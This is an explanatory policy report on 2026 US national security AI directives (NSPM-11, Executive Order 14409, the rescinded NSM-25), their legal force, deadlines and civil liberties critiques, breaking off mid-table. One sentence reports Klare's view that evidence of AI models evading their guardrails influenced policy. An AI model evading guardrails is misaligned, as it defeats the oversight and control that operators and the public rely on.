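# Updating United States national security policy for advanced AI: the directives, the options before Congress and the disputed gaps

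## How federal policy on AI and national security is made, and where it stood before June 2026

United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security consists of the presidential directives, Pentagon policies, contracts and laws that govern how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, and how the government handles the dangers of the most capable models that private companies build. Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most of it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed two documents that substantially changed it. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, covers cyber defence and early government access to advanced models, which companies grant voluntarily. NSPM-11, a memorandum signed on June 5, replaced the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25.

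The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the "national security enterprise" as the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role.

Much of the dispute over the June documents concerns their form. For example, the same sentence about surveillance has very different legal force in a memorandum, a contract and a statute.

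### The instruments, from least to most durable

A presidential memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Those on national security form a separate class, which each administration renames. They were called Presidential Policy Directives under Barack Obama and are called National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs) under Trump, according to *Presidential Directives* (2019), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Trump's second term restarted the numbering, so the AI memorandum NSPM-11 shares its number with a May 2018 memorandum on Iran, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' list. Many of these directives stay classified for years or decades. The two AI memoranda are public, but NSM-25 came with a classified annex and NSPM-11 ordered one within 90 days, so outsiders can judge only part of either.

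A memorandum binds officials, but nobody outside the government can enforce it. NSPM-11 and its predecessor, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both end with a standard clause that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Someone whom an agency surveilled in breach of NSPM-11 would have to sue under the Constitution or a statute. Under the memorandum, an agency that misses a deadline answers only to the White House.

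A president also cannot use a directive to exercise powers that belong to others. NSM-25 told the White House chief of staff to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits for data centres and power lines. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interprets that verb as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and regulations.

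Executive orders are better known than other presidential directives, such as memoranda, but have the same legal force. In *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), Justice Department lawyers advised that a presidential action's effect depends on its substance rather than its title, and that both kinds of document survive a change of administration until a president acts on them. A successor can revoke either with a signature. They differ technically in how they must be published. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) explains that an executive order must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while a memorandum appears there only if the president finds that it has general applicability and legal effect.

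Courts review executive orders mainly to decide whether the president had the power to issue them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test that courts have mostly used since: presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Congress has mostly been silent on what the military may do with AI, so the president's power to act in this area is uncertain.

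A case from 1995 is closer to the present disputes because it concerned government purchasing. Bill Clinton had relied on procurement law to issue an order barring agencies from contracting with firms that permanently replaced strikers. A federal appeals court held the order invalid because it conflicted with a labour statute that guarantees employers the right to hire permanent replacements. A president can therefore make policy through the choice of suppliers only if the policy does not conflict with a statute.

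Below the president, the secretary of defense issues directives that bind the Pentagon's military and civilian staff. The most important one for AI is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It is internal policy, so outsiders generally cannot go to court over a breach. It also has no legal protection against a new administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* quotes a Congressional Research Service note explaining that an incoming president can immediately tell agency heads to withdraw discretionary directives and guidance, while only formal regulations need a slow repeal procedure. Yet Directive 3000.09 has survived three changes of president and lasted far longer than NSM-25 did. An internal rule can last a long time if nobody has a reason to reopen it, but NSPM-11 created one by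 ordering an update within 90 days.

Contracts set much of the working detail of federal AI policy. An agency that buys a model can agree with the seller on permitted uses, but the terms bind only the parties who signed. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it structurally inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her main reason is that a company that objects to the government's actions under an ordinary federal contract must usually keep performing and claim money afterwards, in a process that can take months or years. The government, however, can terminate the contract for its own convenience. Many of the AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form outside the main procurement regulation that gives the parties only the remedies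 they negotiated.

Contract terms can also change quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which in effect removes any restrictions suppliers add to those in law. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, then proposed a similar clause. This lends some support to the argument in Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) that the Pentagon, as the federal government's largest technology buyer, can set terms that spread well beyond military systems.

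Congress most often influences presidential directives through spending. An appropriation is a statute and binds every agency that spends under it, but its provisions generally last a year, so a president who dislikes one can wait for it to lapse and lobby against renewal. A court can enforce a spending limit, but only if someone with a concrete injury sues. Lawmakers have used appropriations to deny salaries to an office created by executive order and to withhold funds from a single section of an order. A lack of money can also stop a directive. Both AI memoranda make their instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations", and NSPM-11 repeats the condition for the AI test range it calls for.

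An ordinary statute stays in force until Congress changes it. It needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. It can bind companies as well as agencies, and courts can enforce it. Congress can also codify a presidential directive, writing its substance into law so that no later president can drop it alone. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or of president. This is hard to dispute as a description of legal durability, since every other instrument here can end with a signature, a renegotiation or the close of a budget year.

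Congress may lack the authority to override a directive by statute if the directive rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Congress also seldom tries to override directives at all. The Congressional Research Service cites a study suggesting that lawmakers have modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders, largely because a president can veto the attempt. According to Rozenshtein, Congress has imposed some reporting requirements and governance structures on military AI, but no substantive rules on which applications the military may pursue. Such rules would usually go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, which has included AI legislation before. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of the NDAA for that fiscal year (House Science Committee, 2026).

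### Why national security systems have their own rules

Federal AI used in "national security systems", a term defined in law, comes under different rules from other federal AI. PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3552*, a plain-language rendering of the statute, lists systems that support intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and any system that the law or an executive order always keeps classified. A contractor's system also counts if it does this work for an agency. Routine business systems, such as those for payroll, logistics and personnel management, are excluded. A single agency can therefore come under both sets of rules, as the Pentagon does for its payroll software and its targeting software.

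The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules on AI for civilian systems, currently in memorandum M-25-21. The National Manager, who is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sets security requirements for national security systems. Statutory text on the government's GovInfo site requires the National Manager to revisit the cybersecurity requirements at least every two years.

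NSM-25 reflects the reasons for the split. It calls for AI governance to be as open to the public as practicable, but much of the work is secret. It is also meant not to interfere with the president's authority as commander in chief to order military operations. The Biden White House still asked for a national security framework "as consistent as possible" with OMB's policies. The Trump White House also asked for maximum consistency, but only "to the extent appropriate", which lets the drafters depart from civilian practice wherever they judge it unsuitable.

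### From NSM-25 to the Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's general order on AI of October 2023, required a memorandum on national security. Biden signed that memorandum, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. It was nearly 40 pages long, and the think tank CSIS called it by far the most comprehensive statement of American national security policy on AI up to then. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired it, including NSC-68, the 1950 document that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union.

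It had three aims. The first was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI by drawing in foreign talent, building computing capacity, guarding companies against espionage and testing models for dangers. The second was for its security agencies to use powerful AI, with safeguards. The third was for the country to help build international rules.

NSM-25 focused on frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. As the technology advances, a model that counts one year may not count the next. Frontier models can do many tasks, some of them dangerous, whereas earlier military AI mostly did one, such as recognising faces. NSM-25 directed government testers to look for models that could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons,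 or carry out malicious acts on their own. Tillipman cites Washington Post reports that by March 2026 Claude, a frontier model made by Anthropic, was generating proposed targets in the American campaign in Iran, and that commanders had come to depend on it. Executive Order 14409 selects models by cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which ones exceed a set threshold.

On the same day as NSM-25, the administration published a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It was the counterpart to OMB's civilian rules and applied to all AI, both new and existing. It banned some uses, required minimum precautions for uses it classed as "high-impact", and made agencies keep inventories of those high-impact uses. Chief AI officers could waive the precautions under certain conditions. CSIS reported that one reason for a separate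 document was that officials could amend it more easily than the memorandum. This also left the detailed safeguards less firmly fixed than the aims they served.

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about whether such rules slowed the agencies down. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that they sped up adoption, because people who doubt a system's safety are slower to try it. CSIS added that staff in large bureaucracies avoid new tools when they fear breaking rules they have never heard of, and that a clear list of what is forbidden removes this fear. The Trump administration argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet for NSPM-11, that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet gives no figures for either charge.

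The change of direction had begun in January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110. Within days he issued the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made "global AI dominance" the goal. It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that goal. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise its civilian rules. NSM-25 fell within the review because it was a product of the revoked order, but Trump did not formally rescind it for another sixteen months. It remained in place even after OMB replaced the civilian rules on which its framework was modelled.

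The same order called for a plan within 180 days, and the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is a list of recommendations and binds nobody by itself. For the Pentagon, it proposed a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, a list of tasks to automate first, and agreements that would give the military priority access to computing power in an emergency. It also acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake, and it called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, praised the evaluation proposal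 but noted that the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did.

In the months before June 2026 the agencies acted mostly through contracts. In January Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" instruction. In February, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its model, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a company out of government work. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The governing document was formally still a Biden memorandum that called for both safeguards and speed, but the Pentagon's purchasing terms already followed a different policy.

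### Agencies' own use, and the dangers of private models

Calls to update this policy can refer to governing how agencies use AI, meaning which tasks they may give it, who checks that it works and who answers for mistakes. They can also refer to governing the dangers of AI that private companies build and sell to anyone, such as a model that helps a stranger break into a power company's network. NSM-25 addressed the two separately. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main contact for testing companies' models. It also stated that the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI that agencies might want for national security work, which the agencies were to evaluate themselves.

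The president has much more power over federal agencies than over private companies. A memorandum is enough to start directing agencies, but the president can give orders to companies only where the Constitution or a statute grants that authority. This is why the testing in NSM-25 was voluntary. The institute was to seek access to at least two frontier models before release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The June 2026 documents roughly follow the same division, with NSPM-11 mainly covering government use and Executive Order 14409 covering private models, again on a voluntary basis.

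Overseeing agencies' use of AI overlaps with overseeing the companies that build it when an agency buys a commercial model, because the government neither designed nor owns the model. Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz both discuss the resulting contracts at length in their assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the government depends on technology it cannot replicate and uses its purchasing to gain some influence over the firms that make it. That influence extends only to companies that want the government's business, and to the terms they accept. An agency could follow every safeguard in its own operations while a company released a dangerous model to the public, and even the strictest testing of companies' models would not stop an agency from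 using a safe model for unlawful surveillance.

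## The case for faster adoption, and what NSPM-11 orders

The Trump administration's case for NSPM-11 is that American security agencies take too long to get good AI, and that the delay has become dangerous. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), this view has gained support inside the White House as frontier models improve quickly and China looks for ways to build its own.

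### The argument from speed

The White House opens the memorandum by arguing that earlier administrations burdened American agencies with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors continued to field AI and autonomous systems for military and intelligence work, with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The text names no country and cites no rival system, so evidence for the claim about competitors has to come from elsewhere.

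The best of that evidence concerns hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model can rapidly find weaknesses in computer networks. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, who thinks China may be closer to a model of that kind than many American policymakers hope. An attacker with such a model can look for holes defenders have not yet found, so an agency that waits six months for an equivalent is exposed during that time. Delay does less harm in other work. An analyst who gets a better tool for summarising documents six months late loses time, but the delay does not make the agency easier to hack.

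The administration also argues that the public has better AI than national security staff. NSPM-11 calls this a "capability gap" and orders agencies to close it. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so an agency must buy a new model, install a copy on approved hardware and get security officials to accept it before its analysts can use it there. Anyone with a subscription can use the same model on the day of its release. If the agency's steps take longer than the interval between releases, its analysts are always at least one model behind. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) treats the instruction as an admission that classification and slow purchasing have left the military behind commercial users. NSPM-11 does not measure the gap, in months or in performance.

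The last part of the argument is that relying on a single supplier is risky. If commanders plan around one company's model and that company changes its terms or withdraws, the military has no replacement ready. The administration had in mind its dispute with Anthropic, whose model commanders in the Iran campaign had come to depend on. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) interprets the memorandum as an offer of closer collaboration to AI companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands.

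In response, NSPM-11 directs agencies to keep several suppliers and bars suppliers from switching off a system the military depends on. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with waivers of up to a year. These instructions conflict somewhat, since agencies must add suppliers quickly while dropping uncooperative ones. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who oversaw policy on emerging capabilities, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

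### The four pillars

The policy section of NSPM-11 has four headings, which it calls pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

On adoption, NSPM-11 requires agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying it, and work closely enough with industry that frontier models reach their staff "without delay". It does not specify which barriers are unnecessary, so each agency has to decide whether, for example, a second legal review before deployment is a barrier or a safeguard.

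Under the adaptation rule, agencies should start with commercial or open-source AI, from large and small suppliers, and fit it to the task. They may commission a custom system or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. They should share whatever they produce across the national security enterprise where possible.

Assurance covers whether the systems work and stay under government control. Agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within law and policy. This pillar also includes the ban on vendor shut-offs and requires "rigorous" security measures and testing.

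The accountability pillar bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and creates no outside body to check on them.

### What the four technical terms require

NSPM-11 defines the four qualities in its assurance pillar, and later testing rules will have to build on those definitions. A system that picks out military vehicles in drone footage can illustrate them.

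Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The vehicle system is reliable if it works in the weather and terrain its makers designed it for. Robustness is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A robust version would still be of some use in smoke, or against an enemy who had painted trucks to fool it.

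Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. For the vehicle system, that could mean training it to look for missile launchers and disregard ambulances. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. An operator would need to be able to notice that the software was flagging school buses, and stop it.

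Nguyen calls this a precise standard that in practice requires agencies to secure a system, test it before they deploy it, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it fails. That reading is generous, because the definitions name properties without setting thresholds. They set no maximum error rate, no minimum score and no limit on how long an operator may take to intervene, and "a level of performance" could be a low one. Controllability also does not require a person to approve an action beforehand, so a system that acted first and let its operator correct it afterwards could meet the definition.

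Steerability may be the hardest of the four to verify. It concerns what happens inside a model, which the AI Action Plan acknowledged engineers often cannot explain. A tester can observe that the vehicle system ignored every ambulance in a trial, but establishing that it has learned to avoid ambulances, and not just white vehicles, is much harder.

All four terms also describe how well a system works, not whether its task is lawful. A fully reliable and controllable system could still carry out an illegal search. NSPM-11 covers legality separately, in the assurance and accountability pillars.

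NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from AI failures and attacks, but no instruction in its public text uses the term. The classified annex may use it.

### Eleven tasks with deadlines

NSPM-11 sets deadlines for eleven tasks, four due 90 days after signing and seven due 120 days after. Most fall to the defense secretary, the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the intelligence agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has one. The last column of the table shows the memorandum's provisions on publication, except in the first row, which shows the status in early December 2026.

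| Task | Responsible officials | Due (2026) | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary | September 3 | No report of its release |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB director | September 3 | Not required |
| Classified annex | None named | September 3 | Secret |
| Computing roadmap, including a test range | President's science and technology adviser; OMB director | September 3 | Not required |
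| Faster purchasing from multiple vendors | Defense secretary; DNI; heads of agencies with intelligence units | October 3 | Not required |
| Partnerships with companies against model theft | Defense and energy secretaries; DNI; NSA director | October 3 | Not required |
| Data and model exchanges | Defense and energy secretaries; DNI; NSA director | October 3 | Not required |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | OPM director | October 3 | Not required |
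| AI training curriculum | DNI; defense secretary | October 3 | Not required |
| Joint strategy for AI risk and baseline security | DNI; defense secretary; NSA director | October 3 | After White House review |
| Standard testing methods | Defense secretary, through NSA director; DNI | October 3 | After White House review, where appropriate |

Other instructions have no deadline. They include the rule on ending contracts, the use of special hiring and pay powers, research on the four technical qualities, and work by the Energy Department to apply AI to national security through its Genesis Mission. Small Wars Journal's summary wrongly gives the contract rule a 90-day deadline and lists the computing roadmap under 120 days instead of 90.

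**Purchasing.** The procurement instruction is the most direct remedy for the capability gap. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must rewrite their processes so they can bring in the most advanced models quickly and from more than one company. NSPM-11 sets no minimum number of vendors or maximum waiting time. Agencies also do not have to report the number of days between a model's public release and its arrival on a classified network, which would be an obvious measure of speed.

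**Computing.** Buying AI faster achieves little if an agency has nowhere to run it. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, and a classified network cannot use those in an ordinary commercial data centre. The roadmap is meant to give every part of the national security enterprise adequate access to computing power. It "should include" high-security facilities for the next generation of systems and a test range where agencies can try AI on national security tasks. The range resembles the virtual proving ground for autonomous systems that the Action Plan proposed in 2025. The deadline applies only to the roadmap, and the range depends on money from Congress.

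**Data and models.** Agencies must start joint exchanges to share data and models for common work. The exchanges must operate across multiple "enclaves", networks that agencies keep separate for security. If one agency has adapted a model to translate a rare dialect, another should be able to use it without paying to repeat the work. Small Wars Journal considers the exchanges and the computing roadmap structural attempts to close the capability gap, and expects both to need sustained money and cooperation between agencies.

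**People.** The AI National Security Strategic Reserve would be a pool of experts from outside government who help when needed. Small Wars Journal calls the idea novel and untested, and foresees trouble with the time security clearances take, conflicts over intellectual property and private-sector pay. By October, OPM had only to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve. The order on training is stricter. By the same date, the defense secretary and the DNI had to develop a curriculum and put it into use, to teach staff how to use AI within the rules and what current models can and cannot do.

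**Governance.** The policy for AI in national security systems succeeds the framework that accompanied NSM-25 and must include requirements for implementation and reporting. Once it and the other central guidance are issued, every agency with a national security function must align its own rules with them and then review those rules each year, so a late central policy also delays the agencies' updates and reviews.

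According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), Trump signed NSPM-12 on June 12, re-establishing the committee that shares responsibility for that policy and letting it issue cybersecurity directives to every agency that runs a national security system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* also gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing policies, almost the same period it had for writing the AI policy, and required it to coordinate a report on classified cloud services with NSPM-11's computing roadmap.

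### What has come out since June

Directive 3000.09 is the deliverable that outsiders have watched most closely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the Pentagon's deadline was in early September and described the directive as the centre of a debate in Washington about using AI to drop bombs. Three months after the deadline, there was no public report of a new version. Horowitz had written in June that officials already expected to revise the directive, so the delay is harder to attribute to surprise.

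It is harder to tell whether officials delivered the rest on time. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to announce that a task is complete, and besides the weapons directive, it anticipates publication of only two of the documents it orders. The public would not necessarily know whether an agency had finished its new purchasing process in September or had not started. The annex is secret. Several deadlines, including those for the reserve and the exchanges, also require officials only to begin something, so a first meeting could technically be enough to meet them.

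The Pentagon did publish one substantial set of AI rules in this period, a 37-page instruction that its chief information officer signed on August 31 and that took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Harper does not connect the instruction with NSPM-11, and the instruction covers software in general, so it should not count as one of the eleven tasks.

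It does give an idea of what detailed rules from this administration look like. The instruction encourages staff to write software with AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input" that must pass the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used and may not enter non-public code into AI tools the Pentagon has not approved.

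### Who welcomed the memorandum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, gave NSPM-11 some of its warmest praise. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling it "an important step" in modernising federal institutions. Carson approved of its attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing facilities and updated guidance on autonomous weapons. A cautious agency would want these as much as a hurried one, because an agency without skilled staff or testing facilities can neither adopt AI well nor check it. ARI also asked Congress to strengthen the AI provisions in the coming year's NDAA, so it did not regard the memorandum as sufficient.

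Nguyen approves for a different reason, crediting the administration with treating both speed and safeguards as requirements instead of trading one for the other. In the trade press, OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* endorses NSPM-11 more simply, as the kind of framework that governments will adopt to speed up innovation and secure a technological advantage.

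Horowitz was more guarded. He found "more continuity than change" from NSM-25 on actual policy and thought the emphasis on human accountability matched what experts in both parties had long recommended. But he had doubts about implementation because, in his view, the White House had spent eighteen months acting as though executive power had no constraints, and public distrust made its promise of accountability less credible.

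### Speed over caution, or a more cautious turn

Commentators have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal, which covers irregular warfare and military affairs, describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Writing in Arms Control Today in September 2026, Klare considers NSPM-11 together with Executive Order 14409 and concludes that the administration has become "more cautious". They differ partly because Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with the Biden memorandum it replaced, while Klare compares it with Trump's own order of January 2025 and the Action Plan that followed.

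Small Wars Journal argues that NSPM-11 keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the layers of review before deployment. In its view, the drafters assumed that agencies could pursue speed and safety at the same time, whereas earlier practice required systems to pass safety checks before deployment.

The deadlines support this. On the day Trump signed it, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which most naturally includes the framework that held the detailed precautions. The replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. Until then, agencies still had the law, their own internal policies and NSPM-11's general principles, but apparently no common list of precautions for high-impact uses. The new purchasing processes and the standard testing methods then fell due on the same day, but the testing methods still had to go through White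 House review before publication. An agency could be buying models under the faster process before it had the common methods for testing them. The assurance pillar requires testing but does not state that it must come before use.

"Decisive shift" still overstates the change a little. One of NSM-25's three aims was to get security agencies to use powerful AI, so the two administrations disagreed more about the order of the steps than about the goal.

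Klare points to three restraints in NSPM-11: the testing requirement, the ban on unlawful surveillance and the rule on ending contracts. He attributes the change of mood to evidence of AI models evading their guardrails, to the dispute with Anthropic and to the hacking ability of Mythos.

Klare's argument relies heavily on the testing requirement, which he quotes misleadingly. His quotation begins "To protect American warfighters … rigorous security and functionality measures". In the original, the words about protecting warfighters introduce the ban on vendor shut-offs, and testing comes in the next sentence, which begins "In addition". The ellipsis makes testing look like the main protection for troops. The testing requirement was also consistent with Trump's earlier policy, because the Action Plan had already called for the government to evaluate frontier models.

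Klare's other two examples are weaker signs of caution. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little restraint if it forbids only what the law already forbids. He fairly describes the rule on ending contracts as a guardrail against contractors with their own agendas. But that rule restrains companies and removes a check on how the government uses their products, which does not make the government more careful in its own conduct.

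His reading fits Executive Order 14409 much better. That order creates a channel for the government to examine powerful models before their public release, and Trump's January 2025 order had nothing similar. The administration seems to have become more cautious about the models private companies release while still wanting its own agencies to adopt AI quickly. Small Wars Journal's reading is closer to the text of NSPM-11 itself.

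### Whether rules were what slowed adoption

Agencies may well be slow to adopt AI, but repealing NSM-25 speeds them up only if NSM-25, or rules like it, held them back. The administration's argument depends on this, so the best reply is that adoption was slow for other reasons.

The timing complicates the White House's claim that NSM-25 slowed adoption. Biden's administration had less than three months to apply NSM-25 before Trump took office and ordered a review of it. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies also came while NSM-25 was formally still in force. In the same fact sheet, the White House calls those agreements a historic step and says NSM-25 burdened adoption and fostered dependence on single vendors. A defender of NSPM-11 could answer that the Pentagon was largely ignoring NSM-25 by May, and that the agreements show how fast it can move when it does. Even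 so, NSM-25 was not much of an obstacle, since officials could disregard it for more than a year.

An October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supports the same conclusion. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that auditors surveyed projects that included target-recognition weapons, and that officials acknowledged AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) adds that the audit found the office that oversees AI had 70 percent fewer staff than it needed, and nearly half of the plan for implementing the guidelines was unfinished. The department's main coordinating council for AI had gone months without meeting.

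Rules that project teams do not follow are unlikely to have slowed those teams much. But the staffing figure could support the other side, because a project that needs approval from an office with most of its positions vacant may wait a long time, and the people waiting will blame the rules. The figures do not include waiting times, so they cannot rule this out, but they do suggest hiring reviewers as a different remedy.

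Pentagon officials and outside analysts have identified other obstacles to adoption. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that an October 2026 Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. Earlier that year, ARI concluded that the Pentagon had overlooked hiring AI specialists in a technology overhaul that included creating 100,000 AI agents, and that bureaucratic hurdles would slow its adoption of AI.

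Drones are a useful comparison because the administration has been trying to speed up their adoption as well. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that "technical and structural challenges" have kept the military from adopting cheap drones in large numbers. Hegseth responded on September 30 by announcing a new command to combine the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. It also instructs officials to discuss new buying powers with Congress and to have the services create careers in robotics. These measures address organisation, staffing and purchasing, which suggests that safeguards on autonomy were not the main obstacle.

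NSPM-11's own list of eleven tasks is further evidence, since five of them deal with purchasing, computing power, shared data and models, outside experts and training. Repealing every AI safeguard would not supply chips or trained staff to an agency that lacks them.

The White House complains in NSPM-11 of "undue bureaucracy" under "previous administrations", which is broad enough to include slow purchasing and rules much older than NSM-25. Read that way, the complaint is well supported, and ARI and Small Wars Journal broadly agree with it. But the evidence is poor for the fact sheet's narrower charge that NSM-25 itself slowed agencies down through "ideological mandates".

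Uncertainty about what the rules permit can also slow adoption, but the solution is a clearer rule. The Pentagon appears to agree. In its September instruction on AI-assisted software, it says it is setting a baseline for security and accountability so that teams can "confidently adopt AI" in critical work. Jake Sullivan made a very similar argument for the safeguards in NSM-25.

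## The case for restoring civil liberties protections

Privacy and civil rights groups object to NSPM-11 mainly because Trump used it to rescind NSM-25 and the accompanying framework, which told agencies which uses of AI were forbidden and what they had to do before trying risky ones. The groups argue that agencies are now bound only by a general promise to obey the law, which is much harder to check than a specific rule.

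The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, made this argument four days after Trump signed NSPM-11. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC wrote that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had taken a similar position the day before the signing. *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI* (Richman, 2026) reports that EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong and clear safeguards.

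Senator Elizabeth Warren also attacked the administration's AI policy in June, but on other grounds. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Warren wrote to Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, to ask for hearings. In the letter, she called the voluntary model review in Executive Order 14409 a "free pass" for AI companies and complained of loopholes in chip export controls. Warren shares the critics' general worry about weak safeguards, but her letter is not evidence about the surveillance rules.

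EPIC is right that NSPM-11 contains no replacement for the framework, but its statement omits that NSPM-11 ordered one by September 3. As of early December, there was no public report of the replacement policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it restores any civil liberties protections.

### The 2024 rules and what became of them

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI used as part of a national security system. It banned nine uses outright. It also required precautions for "high-impact" uses, meaning those where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger privacy, civil liberties, safety or national security. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

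- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job, immigration status or rights
- determining someone's immigration status
- activities that the civilian AI rules of the time already listed as risky, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration
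- handling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon
- running malicious software that could rewrite code or spread without human oversight in dangerous ways
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

NSPM-11 has no high-impact category, so it drops all seven. The table compares the nine bans and the main precautions with the closest language in NSPM-11. "Weakened" means NSPM-11 covers the subject in more general terms, and "dropped" means its public text has no equivalent.

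| 2024 framework | Closest text in NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling or tracking of people solely for exercising constitutional rights | Ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance; duty to respect the Constitution | Weakened |
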